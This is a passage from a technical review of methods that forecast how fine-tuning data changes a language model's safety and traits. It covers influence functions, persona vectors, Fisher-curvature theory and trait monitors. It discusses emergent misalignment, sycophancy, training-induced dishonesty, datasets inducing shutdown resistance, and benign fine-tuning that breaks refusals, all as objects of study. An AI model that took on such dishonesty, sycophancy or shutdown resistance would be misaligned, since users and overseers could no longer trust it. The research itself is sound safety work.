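Paulo and colleagues do not discuss the earlier paper, but their results partly rebut it. Li and colleagues mainly scored the methods on whether they found examples with the expected label. The mixture of good and bad advice shows that a method can be worse at finding those examples but slightly better at predicting the effect of removing examples. Still, a method that picks harmless Alpaca examples nearly every time has failed, because training on harmless examples alone left the model safe.

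EK-FAC's failure in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests is compatible with its success on bad advice. Random subsets of 1 percent differ little from one another, so predicting their effects requires precise scores. Removing the top or bottom fifth of a ranking requires only roughly correct scores, and averaging over 12 retrainings removes much of the noise. The evidence so far supports using approximate influence functions to choose which examples to remove, but gives no reason to trust their estimates of how large the effect will be.

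In experiments by Li and colleagues, the best method used no gradients. It compares the model's internal activations on a training example with those on the harmful answer. When 8 percent of the data was harmful, the example it ranked first was harmful 98 percent of the time on Llama and 96 percent on Mistral. But its top 20 contained only about half of the 20 harmful examples on Llama and 16 percent on Mistral.

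## Forecasts from the model's activations

Li and colleagues' best method used activations, which take only forward passes to compute, so a developer can collect them for a whole dataset before training on it. To forecast sycophancy or hallucination from them, the developer also needs to know which activations are associated with that trait.

### Extracting a trait direction

Like the compliance direction described earlier, any trait direction is a difference between two averages, both taken at the same layer:

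v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

For sycophancy, *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses 100 questions in which a user states a false belief. Each question comes with one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. The model reads both answers, and its activations are averaged over each answer's tokens before going into the two means.

Trait directions can also be extracted using instructions instead of written answers. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty and sycophancy. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that called for it and five that contradicted it, combined every prompt with 30 questions, and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. They then added candidate directions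 to the model's activations as it ran, and chose a layer where this steering changed the answers strongly but left them coherent. The steering test is needed because a direction can separate two sets of texts without affecting what the model writes.

In all four main models studied, the activation directions for desirable traits overlapped, so a forecast of lower honesty may partly reflect a change in harmlessness. Hallucination is harder to measure from activations. When *Neural Transparency* (2025) used system prompts that called for traits at five levels of strength, the activations tracked the level of hallucination only weakly.

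### The projection difference

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used such directions to make forecasts in *Persona Vectors*. They extract each vector from answers that the model itself writes. To assess a training example, they have the untrained model write its own answer y′ to the training prompt x, and compare it with the training answer y:

projection difference = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a is the activation at the chosen layer. The forecast is the average over a dataset. If the forecast is positive, the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do, and learning to imitate them should strengthen the trait.

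Subtracting the score of the model's own answers from the score of the training answers measures how far the training data differs from the model's current behavior. If flattering training answers score 2.0 along a sycophancy direction and the model's own answers score 0.5, the difference is 1.5. If the model's own answers already score 1.9, the difference is only 0.1, and the model has almost no sycophancy left to learn from the same data.

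The projection difference does not account for the learning rate or the number of training steps, so it cannot predict the size of a change by itself. A developer would have to fine-tune on several datasets with the same recipe, fit a line relating the measured trait scores to the projection differences, and use that line to forecast the score for a new dataset.

The correlation across those datasets can be high even when single forecasts are poor. If the true shifts are spread evenly from 0 to 90 points on a 100-point scale and forecasts typically miss by 10 points, the correlation is still about 0.93. But those forecasts are too imprecise to separate a shift of 2 points from a shift of 8. The shift from one update would be smaller than almost all the shifts used to fit the line.

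### From influence functions to the projection difference

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues (FAR.AI and EleutherAI) derive the projection difference by simplifying the influence formula, −∇φ·H⁻¹g(z), in several steps.

Researchers often define the behavior φ as the loss on one test answer, which depends on the answer's wording and subject as well as on the trait. Kowal and colleagues instead use the activation along a trait direction, v·a(x_test), and call the resulting score Concept Influence. One of their test answers recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to data about criminality and conspiracy theories. Because the activation is measured at one layer, Concept Influence counts a change along v in full even if later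 layers don't use it.

Next they set the Hessian H to the identity matrix, which leaves −∇(v·a)·g(z), the dot product of the first-order forecast. This discards the curvature, which can matter a lot, and matters more the longer the run. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) studied students that learn from a teacher with a known vector added to its activations. After one step, rescaling by the Fisher information matrix brought the student's vector substantially closer to the teacher's.

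The chain rule then splits both gradients at the chosen layer. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of that layer's activations with respect to the weights, and let ∇ₐℓ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The score becomes

−v·M ∇ₐℓ(z), where M = J(x_test) J(z)ᵀ

M is a tangent kernel for activations. Training on z pushes the activations on z's text in the direction −∇ₐℓ, and M maps this push to the change in activations on the test prompt.

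Setting M to the identity leaves −v·∇ₐℓ(z), which doesn't depend on the test prompt. For example, suppose the activations have two entries, v = (1, 0), and training pushes the activations by (0.1, 1), slightly towards the trait and strongly towards, say, a terser style. The simplified forecast is +0.1. If the top row of the true M is (1, −0.5), the trait changes by 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. If the top row is zero, the trait doesn't change. This simplification should therefore cause the largest errors when the training data and the test prompts have little in common.

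Without the test prompt, the score also can't indicate which questions the model will answer badly. Some questions draw much worse answers than others, and the starting model's activations partly predict which ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions, but fitting them required alignment scores from finished fine-tuning runs.

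Finally, Kowal and colleagues replace the push −∇ₐℓ with a(x, y) − a(x, y′), which gives the projection difference. They argue informally, without a derivation, that the push moves activations towards those that make the training answer more likely, so it should resemble the difference between the activations on the two answers. (They write the formulas without the minus sign, but this step requires it because the loss gradient points away from the training answer.) The resemblance is loose because the activations on an answer also reflect its subject, so an honest explanation of how swindlers lie might score high along a dishonesty direction.

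A simpler score, the Vector Filter, leaves out the model's own answer and uses only v·a(x, y). This saves the time needed to generate answers, but it rates an example as risky even if the model would have written nearly the same answer.

### Tests on mixed and real data

Kowal and colleagues compared the scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models in the *Persona Vectors* code. They used four datasets, each an even mixture of benign and bad examples: political opinions, medical advice, computer code and solutions to school maths problems. They trained a model with LoRA for one pass over a mixture, then had a language model rate the trained model's answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. The researchers then removed the examples that each method ranked highest or lowest, and retrained.

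For the evil trait in Qwen, filtering with Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice. On the maths data, the Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. The identity kernel would explain this pattern, because wrong arithmetic has little visible connection with evil, and any effect it has on other questions depends on the links that M describes.

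The methods ranked differently for sycophancy. For Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical advice datasets, and it beat influence functions on all four. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the subtraction helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before training. On Llama, influence functions did worse than the vector-based methods for both traits.

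| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Model required |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 s | Starting model |
| Projection difference | 142 s | Starting model |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | Fine-tuned model |
| Influence functions | 1,161 s | Fine-tuned model |

The times for the two gradient methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. At these rates, a million examples would take 39 hours with the projection difference and more than 13 days with influence functions. Only the Vector Filter and the projection difference are forecasts, because the gradient methods, as tested, used answers from the fine-tuned model. Those answers may account for part of the gradient methods' advantage on the maths data.

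A test on real data used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may be partly due to training on less data, since the score tended to rise with the amount of data. Even training on all the conversations raised the evil score by less than two points, and a line fitted to deliberately harmful datasets would be of little use for predicting changes that small.

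### Why a shift in activations may not change behavior

A forecast from projections has to predict both how far training will move the activations along v and how that movement will change the model's answers. Nghiem and colleagues measured the movement during training, so their experiments test only the second prediction. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned. A monitor that tracked a single evil vector, extracted as in *Persona Vectors*, missed 3.7 percent of dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5 percent of safe ones. A monitor that combined all seven trait directions missed 1.8 percent and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent. A forecast along a single direction would have trouble matching even the single-vector monitor, because it has to predict the movement that the monitor measures.

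Harmless training also moves activations a long way. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and other copies on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, training on the harmless answers moved the activations 72 percent as far in the space of the seven traits as training on the dangerous ones did. Across the four models, however, at most 0.46 percent of answers were misaligned after the harmless training, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 percent after the dangerous training.

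The link between movement and behavior also varies between models. Without recalibration, the seven-trait monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After recalibration on that model's own runs, it missed 16.4 percent of them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on a steered teacher's output always learned the teacher's vector, even when the teacher's trait did not show up in their answers.

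Hallucination and malice can also respond differently to the same data. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on flawed medical and maths data and tested it every two steps. On the medical data, hallucination rose from step 2 and evil answers from about step 15. On the maths data, the hallucination score passed 60 while the evil score stayed below 0.75. These scores are judges' ratings of answers, not forecasts, but an accurate forecast would have to predict hallucination from both datasets and malice from only the medical data.

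### How stable the directions are

A direction extracted before training is useful only if it still represents the same thing as the weights change. The evidence on this is fairly encouraging. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B and found that they still steered the finished model. In the ASCENT experiments, however, the safety gradients had changed direction noticeably after 16 steps of fine-tuning. Steering is a less strict test, because a vector can change direction quite far and still steer the model.

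Training can also weaken a direction. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) added a refusal vector to a model's activations during training, hoping to strengthen its refusals. Afterwards the vector had less effect on the model, and a vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker than normal. They suggest that the training data favored compliance, so the model learned to work around the vector. If a developer uses the same direction to shape training and to forecast the result, the forecast may therefore be misleading.

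### Forecasting a rate directly

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes forecasts without using trait directions. Its method, Manipulating Data Features, averages the starting model's last-token activations across the training examples. It then adds this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations while the model answers test questions. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behavior, so it is in the same units as the measured result.

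The table compares forecasts for Qwen3-14B with the rates after training, in percent. In the first four rows, the training data contain a hidden preference, and the rate is how often the model names the preferred item. In the other rows, it is how often the model gives unsafe answers.

| Training data | Before | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
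| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Instructions, some on safety | 40.8 | 47.3 | 41.9 |
| Instructions, none on safety | 40.8 | 52.1 | 44.9 |
| Secure code | 40.8 | 45.1 | 47.9 |
| Insecure code | 40.8 | 44.9 | 45.4 |

The forecast has the right sign in seven of eight cases, but always predicting an increase would do equally well. It ranks the two code datasets as the least damaging to safety, although they did the most damage. The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close, but the one for Reagan is off by 76 points.

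In the New York case, training on control data without the hidden preference also cut the rate, to 0.8 percent, so the preference probably had little to do with the drop. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar instability with neutral data. Preferences moved in no consistent direction, and those that were strongest at the start fluctuated most. A developer would therefore need a control run to tell how much of a measured change a forecast should have predicted.

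Choosing α is also a problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the best result, but a developer doesn't know before training which result is best. For the instructions that included safety topics, the forecast was 47.3 percent at α = 2 and 0.5 percent at α = 3, where the added vector disrupts the model's answers. Subtracting the vector, with α = −2, gave 48 percent. If adding and subtracting the same vector both make the model less safe, that effect may come from disturbing the activations rather than from anything in the data.

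The method took about 450 seconds of processor time for the pandas and New York datasets, compared with about 2,500 and 1,700 seconds for the fine-tuning. Given these times, it will often be better to run the fine-tuning and test the result.

### Traits that nobody thought to test

The projection difference can only predict changes in traits for which someone has extracted a direction. Bhalla and colleagues search for changes without choosing the traits in advance. They analyze DPO data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive on any given text. They measure how much more active each group of related features is on preferred answers than on rejected ones. This resembles a projection difference, but it compares the preferred answer with the rejected one instead of the model's own, and it uses thousands of directions instead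 of one.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and compared its answers before and after. The forecasts explained 90 percent of the variation in how much different feature groups changed, and 58 percent for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. The search found that some of the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer of them. It also found data that rewarded sycophancy about speculative physics, which increased after training, while scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed. A single sycophancy direction averaged over the dataset could easily have missed such a narrow change. However, the comparison used prompts from the training set, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of how well the method forecasts behavior on unrelated prompts. The experiments also used DPO, and the results may not carry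 over to supervised fine-tuning, whose data contain no rejected answers.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that data on business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release. To help researchers test forecasts, they built 6,575 small datasets that each induce one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. Many of these datasets read like ordinary training data. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample picked the intended behavior from the list of eight 21 percent of the time (chance is 12.5 percent). A GPT-5.6 model picked it 57 percent of the time. An activation-based forecast has to pick the intended behavior more than 57 percent of the time to be more useful than asking a language model to read the data.

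## Curvature of the safety behavior: forecasts with the Fisher matrix

A developer who has no particular trait in mind can instead ask how far an update will move a model's answers to harmful requests from the aligned model's answers, whatever form the change takes. The usual measure is the KL divergence. It has no slope at the aligned weights, where it is at its minimum, so the leading term of its expansion is the curvature term:

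divergence after the update ≈ ½ dᵀF d

F is the Fisher information matrix, which is built from gradients of the model's log-probabilities:

F = average of q qᵀ, where q = ∇log p(answer)

The average covers a set of harmful requests and the answers the aligned model would give to them, weighted by their probabilities. The forecast is half the average of (q·d)², where q·d is the first-order forecast of the change in one answer's log-probability. Squaring discards the sign, so the updates d and −d get the same forecast, even if one makes the model more cautious and the other less cautious.

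The direction of an update can matter far more than its length. The eigenvalues of F give the curvature along its main directions. A step of length 0.1 causes a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 along a direction with curvature 100, but only 0.00005 along one with curvature 0.01.

Unlike the divergence, the refusal margin has a nonzero slope at the aligned weights, so it can be forecast to first order. A model that can only refuse or comply, with a margin of 7 logits, refuses with probability p = 0.9991. If an update changes the margin by Δm, the quadratic forecast of the divergence is ½ p(1 − p)(Δm)². When the margin falls by half a logit, the forecast is 0.0001, which is close to the true value. When it falls by all 7 logits, the model complies half the time, and the forecast is 0.02 but the true divergence is 0.69. The forecast is too low because the Fisher matrix describes the curvature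 at the aligned weights, where the model almost always refuses and the divergence is nearly flat.

### Why random updates should be harmless

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) base a theory of safety damage on the quadratic forecast. They divide alignment into skills, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical answers, and give each skill a distribution of ideal answers. Damage to a skill is the drop in the average log-probability of its ideal answers. They assume that the starting model gives every ideal answer with exactly the ideal probability. The damage then equals the KL divergence, and the linear term is zero.

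Real models don't fully meet this assumption, and many comply with some harmful requests even before fine-tuning. For such a model, the damage can have a linear term of either sign, which outweighs the quadratic term when the update is small enough. An appendix replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the damage from any small update is at least the quadratic term minus a cubic error. This still rules out a linear term, because with one, a small update in the direction that improves the skill would improve it by more than the weaker assumption allows.

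If updates pointed in random directions, fine-tuning would be safe. For a random step of length η in a model with n weights, the expected damage is

η² × (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and F has 100 directions with curvature 100 and zero curvature in all others. A random step of length 0.1 then causes an expected divergence of about 6 billionths, while a step of the same length along one of the 100 sensitive directions causes a divergence of 0.5. Springer and colleagues use this calculation as a null model and reject it because harmless fine-tuning breaks refusals, often within a few steps.

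Other work also suggests that updates are not random. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. Over all the weights, the cosine was near zero. Over the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most, it was between 0.10 and 0.12 in parts of the final layers, whereas random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Even the near-zero cosine over all the weights could be well above chance. With 8 billion weights, a random cosine is about 0.00001, so a cosine of 0.001 would be about 90 times larger. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) argues that fine-tuned models revert along a persistent direction set early in training.

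The belief that safety depends on a small part of the weights comes in large part from pruning experiments that Boyi Wei and co-authors published in 2024. As Springer and colleagues describe them, removing a particular 3 percent of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3 percent had a negligible effect. This shows that safety is concentrated but doesn't show that it lies in a handful of directions, because 3 percent of a model with 7 billion weights is 210 million weights. A random update would put about 3 percent of its squared length in those weights. Pruning also sets weights to zero, which is usually a much larger change than gentle fine-tuning makes. It is therefore weak evidence about curvature at the aligned weights.

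### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues explain the damage by a curve in the path that training takes. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights, H the Hessian of that loss, and P the projection onto the k directions in which F has its largest eigenvalues. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the k largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
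2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient g has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so the length of Pg is at most ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the length of F^½ P H g is at least γ.

The third part combines two curvatures. F describes how sharply safety changes as the weights move, and H describes how the fine-tuning gradient changes.

The theory treats training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously against the gradient. Time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights start with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate +Hg, and the path is

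w(t) − w(0) = −t g + ½ t² H g + terms of order t³

If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does no damage, but the second can still move the weights along those directions by a distance that grows with t².

Fine-tuning can change safety behavior even when its first step does not, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose weights a and b are measured from their aligned values, a has no effect on safety, b has safety curvature 100, and the fine-tuning loss is a + 0.5ab. The gradient is (1 + 0.5b, 0.5a), which is (1, 0) at the start, so training at first moves only a. After a short training time t, a has fallen to about −t and the gradient for b is about −0.5t, so b rises. By then b has reached about 0.25t², which causes a divergence of ½ × 100 × (0.25t²)², or about 3.1t⁴. Doubling the training time from t = 0.1 to t = 0.2 therefore increases the divergence about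 sixteenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.005.

This is the t⁴ law. In general, the leading term of the bound is γ²t⁴/8, and in the example γ is 5. The formal statement also multiplies by λ, but the proof does not produce that factor, because γ already includes F. If the gradient has a substantial component in the sensitive directions, the weights move in those directions in proportion to t, so the damage grows with t² and doubling the time only quadruples it.

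A one-step forecast cannot detect this mechanism. The first SGD step in the example changes a but not b, so the second-order forecast for that step is correctly zero, and the damage starts with the second step.

Some behavioral evidence fits this account. Guo and colleagues also tried a ranking method by Zihan Guan and co-authors that selects training examples by how strongly they conflict with safety. They took a Llama model that had received extra safety training and trained it on the 100 Alpaca examples ranked least conflicting. Its ASR rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for random examples. Curvature could explain this rise if the selected data had little initial overlap, but a ranking that measures the overlap badly would explain it equally well.

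### How far the t⁴ law can be trusted

Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable", but this is true only if all three conditions hold, and they never measured the third. The abstract listed for *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the same theory more cautiously. It calls the conditions "sufficient to guarantee degradation" and the Fisher matrix "a proxy" for the degree of degradation. All four of its authors worked on the earlier paper.

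The law is a lower bound for early training. It assumes smooth functions and plain gradient flow, which leaves out Adam, the noise from small batches and LoRA. Adam alone could change the result, because its update can have a large component in the sensitive directions even when the gradient has none. The bound is also uninformative at the very start of training if there is any initial overlap, because the overlap is subtracted from the drift and shrinks more slowly than the drift as t goes to zero. In the two-weight example, allowing for an initial overlap of 0.01 makes the bound uninformative until t = 0.04.

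The proof also has a gap. The damage formula leaves a cubic error of order t³ along the path, which can exceed the t⁴ bound when t is small. The gap closes under the stricter condition that the initial gradient changes none of the model's answer probabilities on the safety prompts. Those probabilities then change only in proportion to t², and the divergence is at most of order t⁴. But the t⁴ coefficient also includes the curvature of the log-probabilities along g, which the theory omits and which could add to the damage from the drift or cancel it.

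A further appendix lets the sensitive directions rotate during training. The rotation subtracts a term that also grows with t², so the bound holds only if the coupling is stronger than the rotation, although the main text describes the effect as a minor correction. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning preserves the geometry of the loss landscape for harmful content, which would suggest that the rotation is small.

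The paper doesn't test the growth rate, because the researchers measured each model's harmfulness only before and after training. Guo and colleagues start from the same quadratic expansion and don't test the growth rate either, but their results suggest how soon the law must stop applying. Benign fine-tuning raised the ASR of one Llama model from 0 to 67 percent with 100 examples and to 68 percent with 5,000. At their usual settings, these runs are 25 and 1,250 updates long, so 25 updates were enough to produce nearly all of the increase.

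The suddenness of real safety failures is poor evidence for the law, though Springer and colleagues say the law explains it, because damage can grow just as steeply when the weights move in a straight line. If training lowers the earlier model's 7-logit margin at a constant rate, the divergence is 0.003 after a fall of 1.75 logits, 0.026 after 3.5, and 0.69 after 7. The first doubling of the fall multiplies the damage by 9 and the second by 27, even though the path has no curvature. A proper test would measure the divergence and the movement into the sensitive directions after 1, 2, 4 and 8 updates, and check whether the movement grows with the square of the time.

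### Estimating the matrix

The Fisher matrix of a model with 3 billion weights has 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Researchers simplify it in three ways, and each makes it less accurate.

They compute a separate block for every weight matrix and ignore the terms that link different matrices, as EK-FAC usually does between layers. Suppose the change in one layer raises an answer's log-probability by 1 and the change in another lowers it by 1. The two cancel, so the answer's true contribution to the average of (q·d)² is zero, but separate blocks give 1 + 1 = 2. If both changes raise it by 1, the true contribution is 4 and the blocks still give 2.

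A single block is still too large, so Springer and colleagues compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers by multiplying it by a matrix of random signs. This roughly preserves lengths and angles, but two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 after compression. If an update's true cosine with the safety gradients is smaller than that, its score is mostly noise. The noise grows with the length of the update, so the score then mainly measures how far the weights moved.

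A forecaster evaluating one update needs neither shortcut. They can compute q for one sampled answer at a time, take its dot product with d, square the result and discard the gradient, or they can run a trial update. Compression becomes worthwhile when the forecaster has thousands of candidate updates to compare.

The true Fisher matrix averages over answers sampled from the model. The third simplification is to use the *empirical* Fisher matrix, which replaces these samples with fixed texts, such as refusals from a dataset. In the model that can only refuse or comply, the true curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), while the empirical version, computed on refusals, is proportional to (1 − p)². The empirical value is about 1,100 times too small at a margin of 7 logits, and nine times too large if the model refuses only 10 percent of the time.

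Guo and colleagues report that extra safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues of the safety matrix by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, and conclude that alignment makes the safety geometry flatter. But they computed the matrix on refusals from the same dataset they used for the training. A model that has learned to predict those refusals has small gradients on them, and shrinking the gradients by a factor of 10 shrinks the eigenvalues by a factor of 100. So the drop does not necessarily mean that refusals became harder to disturb.

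Fixed answers also change the average of q, which is exactly zero when the answers come from the model itself. With fixed answers, the average q̄ is usually nonzero and is an ordinary safety gradient. If q̄ dominates the empirical matrix, then dᵀF d is close to (q̄·d)², which is the square of a first-order forecast and so loses the forecast's sign.

### Is the safety curvature low-rank?

To check the first part of their condition, Springer and colleagues computed the compressed empirical matrix on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset. In every type of weight matrix, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. This is partly because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. The steep drop in size among those 100 is more informative, but the paper has no comparison with a matrix computed on other text.

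Guo and colleagues made that comparison with SciQ, a set of science questions. The largest eigenvalue in each block accounted for 49 percent of the sum of the top 64 on safety data and 27 percent on science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72 and 22 percent. They estimated the rank at 8 for safety and 11 for science, so both matrices are low-rank, and the safety matrix is only somewhat more concentrated. Refusals resemble one another more than answers to science questions do, which could by itself make their gradients more alike.

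Springer and colleagues also prove that the matrix has low rank because the model's activations do. If the error signals in a layer lie in r dimensions, the rank of its Fisher block is at most r times the layer's width. For r = 10 and a width of 4,096, that allows up to 40,960 directions, which is few compared with 16.8 million weights but still a large number. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* argues that these directions do not belong to safety alone. If safety shares them with ordinary skills, fine-tuning on an ordinary task is less likely to start out orthogonal to them.

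### The Overlap Score

The main experiment of Springer and colleagues tests whether the matrix can tell dangerous training data from safe data. For each weight matrix they take the change ΔW that fine-tuning made, compress it with the same random signs as the gradients, and compute

Overlap Score = (compressed ΔW)ᵀ F (compressed ΔW)

This is the quadratic forecast, apart from the factor of ½ and the simplifications. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, with and without LoRA, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

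| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 1.76 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 2.68 |
| GSM8K, 100 random | 1.38 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 riskiest | 3.70 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.94 |
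| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.55 |

Llama became very slightly safer after LoRA training on the summaries and on GSM8K, although the paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

After full fine-tuning, the two advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the first three datasets had much lower scores. The exception was the set of 100 Alpaca examples that He's gradient-matching method ranks as riskiest, whose scores were not clearly higher than those of the benign sets. Springer and colleagues blame noise from the compression or the variety of the Alpaca examples.

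Developers most need help with that exception. Bad medical advice is easy to recognize by reading it, but the risky Alpaca examples look harmless and still raised Llama's rating to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random ones. The score also matched the type of data better than the amount of damage. GSM8K is in the low-scoring group, yet it left Qwen with a rating of 3.42, not far below the 3.86 for bad medical advice. The length of ΔW alone would have been a useful baseline, because moving the weights further in the same direction raises the score.

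A developer can compute the score only after fine-tuning, because its formula contains ΔW, the difference between the finished weights and the original ones. By then, the developer could simply test the model. The researchers nevertheless present the score as a way to assess risk before anyone observes a failure, and write that it needs only the fine-tuning dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. The score therefore explains the change in safety behavior after the fact, although computing it does not require harmful answers from the trained model.

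With LoRA, the Overlap Score showed no clear relation to harmfulness, even though Llama's ratings ranged from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that make a Fisher matrix from the original weights less reliable. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) treats the LoRA update as one strong component added to a weight matrix, and shows that the component produces a new leading direction once its strength exceeds a threshold set by the matrix's singular values. Researchers could test Springer and colleagues' explanation by checking whether the Overlap Score predicts harmfulness in layers where the update stays below this threshold.

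The paper also suggests that LoRA strengthens the curvature coupling, which a first-order score would miss. This is less convincing, because ΔW already contains all the movement that the coupling caused.

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses the Fisher matrix to prevent loss of alignment by restricting LoRA updates in sensitive directions. It suggests predicting alignment risk from curvature as future research.

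### Turning the theory into a forecast

If the theory is right, a forecast should use γ, the strength of the coupling, rather than an Overlap Score computed with the first update in place of ΔW. The first update would have almost no overlap with the sensitive directions for any dataset, so that score would be close to zero whether the data was safe or dangerous. Springer and colleagues recommend estimating γ before training, but they also describe the curvature calculation as computationally prohibitive.

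Computing the full Hessian is infeasible, but calculating γ requires only the product Hg. A forecaster can approximate this product by moving a copy of the weights a short distance h along g, recomputing the training gradient and dividing the change in the gradient by h. If the remaining eigenvalues of F are negligible, γ² is roughly the average of (q·Hg)² over sampled answers to harmful requests. This estimate requires one extra training gradient and the same safety gradients as before. The forecaster could then compare the forecast γ²t⁴/8 with the divergence after a few SGD steps, which would test the theory and the forecast together.

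The forecaster should compute the average of (q·g)² first, because it shows whether the t⁴ case applies. A rival theory, *Local Edits, Global Spillover* by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, assumes the opposite, that every direction in which the training examples can push the weights also affects other prompts. They call the weakest such effect the tangent-space overlap. For training with squared error, they prove that even without any bending of the path, the average squared change on other prompts is at least proportional to the square of this overlap times the square of the edit's size.

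If a single training example's output has a gradient of length 5, raising that output by 1 moves the weights by 0.2. If a move of length 1 in that direction changes the outputs on other prompts by a root mean square of 0.2, the edit changes them by 0.04. With all the gradients ten times as large, the same increase in output would move the weights by only 0.02 but still change the other outputs by 0.04. This is why Awasthi and colleagues conclude that keeping the weights close to their starting values cannot by itself prevent side effects.

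Their bound covers a whole fine-tuning run, provided the weights stay close enough to their starting values for the gradients to remain nearly constant. It weakens as the number of training examples grows, because it depends on the least harmful direction among them. It applies to the size of the change on other prompts, not to whether the change is for the worse. Their experiments used linear and simple non-linear models, not language models, and found that the side effects followed the tangent-space overlap rather than the similarity of the inputs.

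## Forecasting a reinforcement learning step

Most of the forecasts so far assume that someone has already written the training answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes them itself during training. It gives several answers to each question, a grader assigns each answer a reward, and the update makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. But the update can also strengthen other traits the rewarded answers share, such as a confident tone or a habit of agreeing with the user, even when the grader gives no reward for those traits.

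A common form of RL for language models is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. An answer's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. With plain SGD, the update is

d = η × average of A ∇log p(answer)

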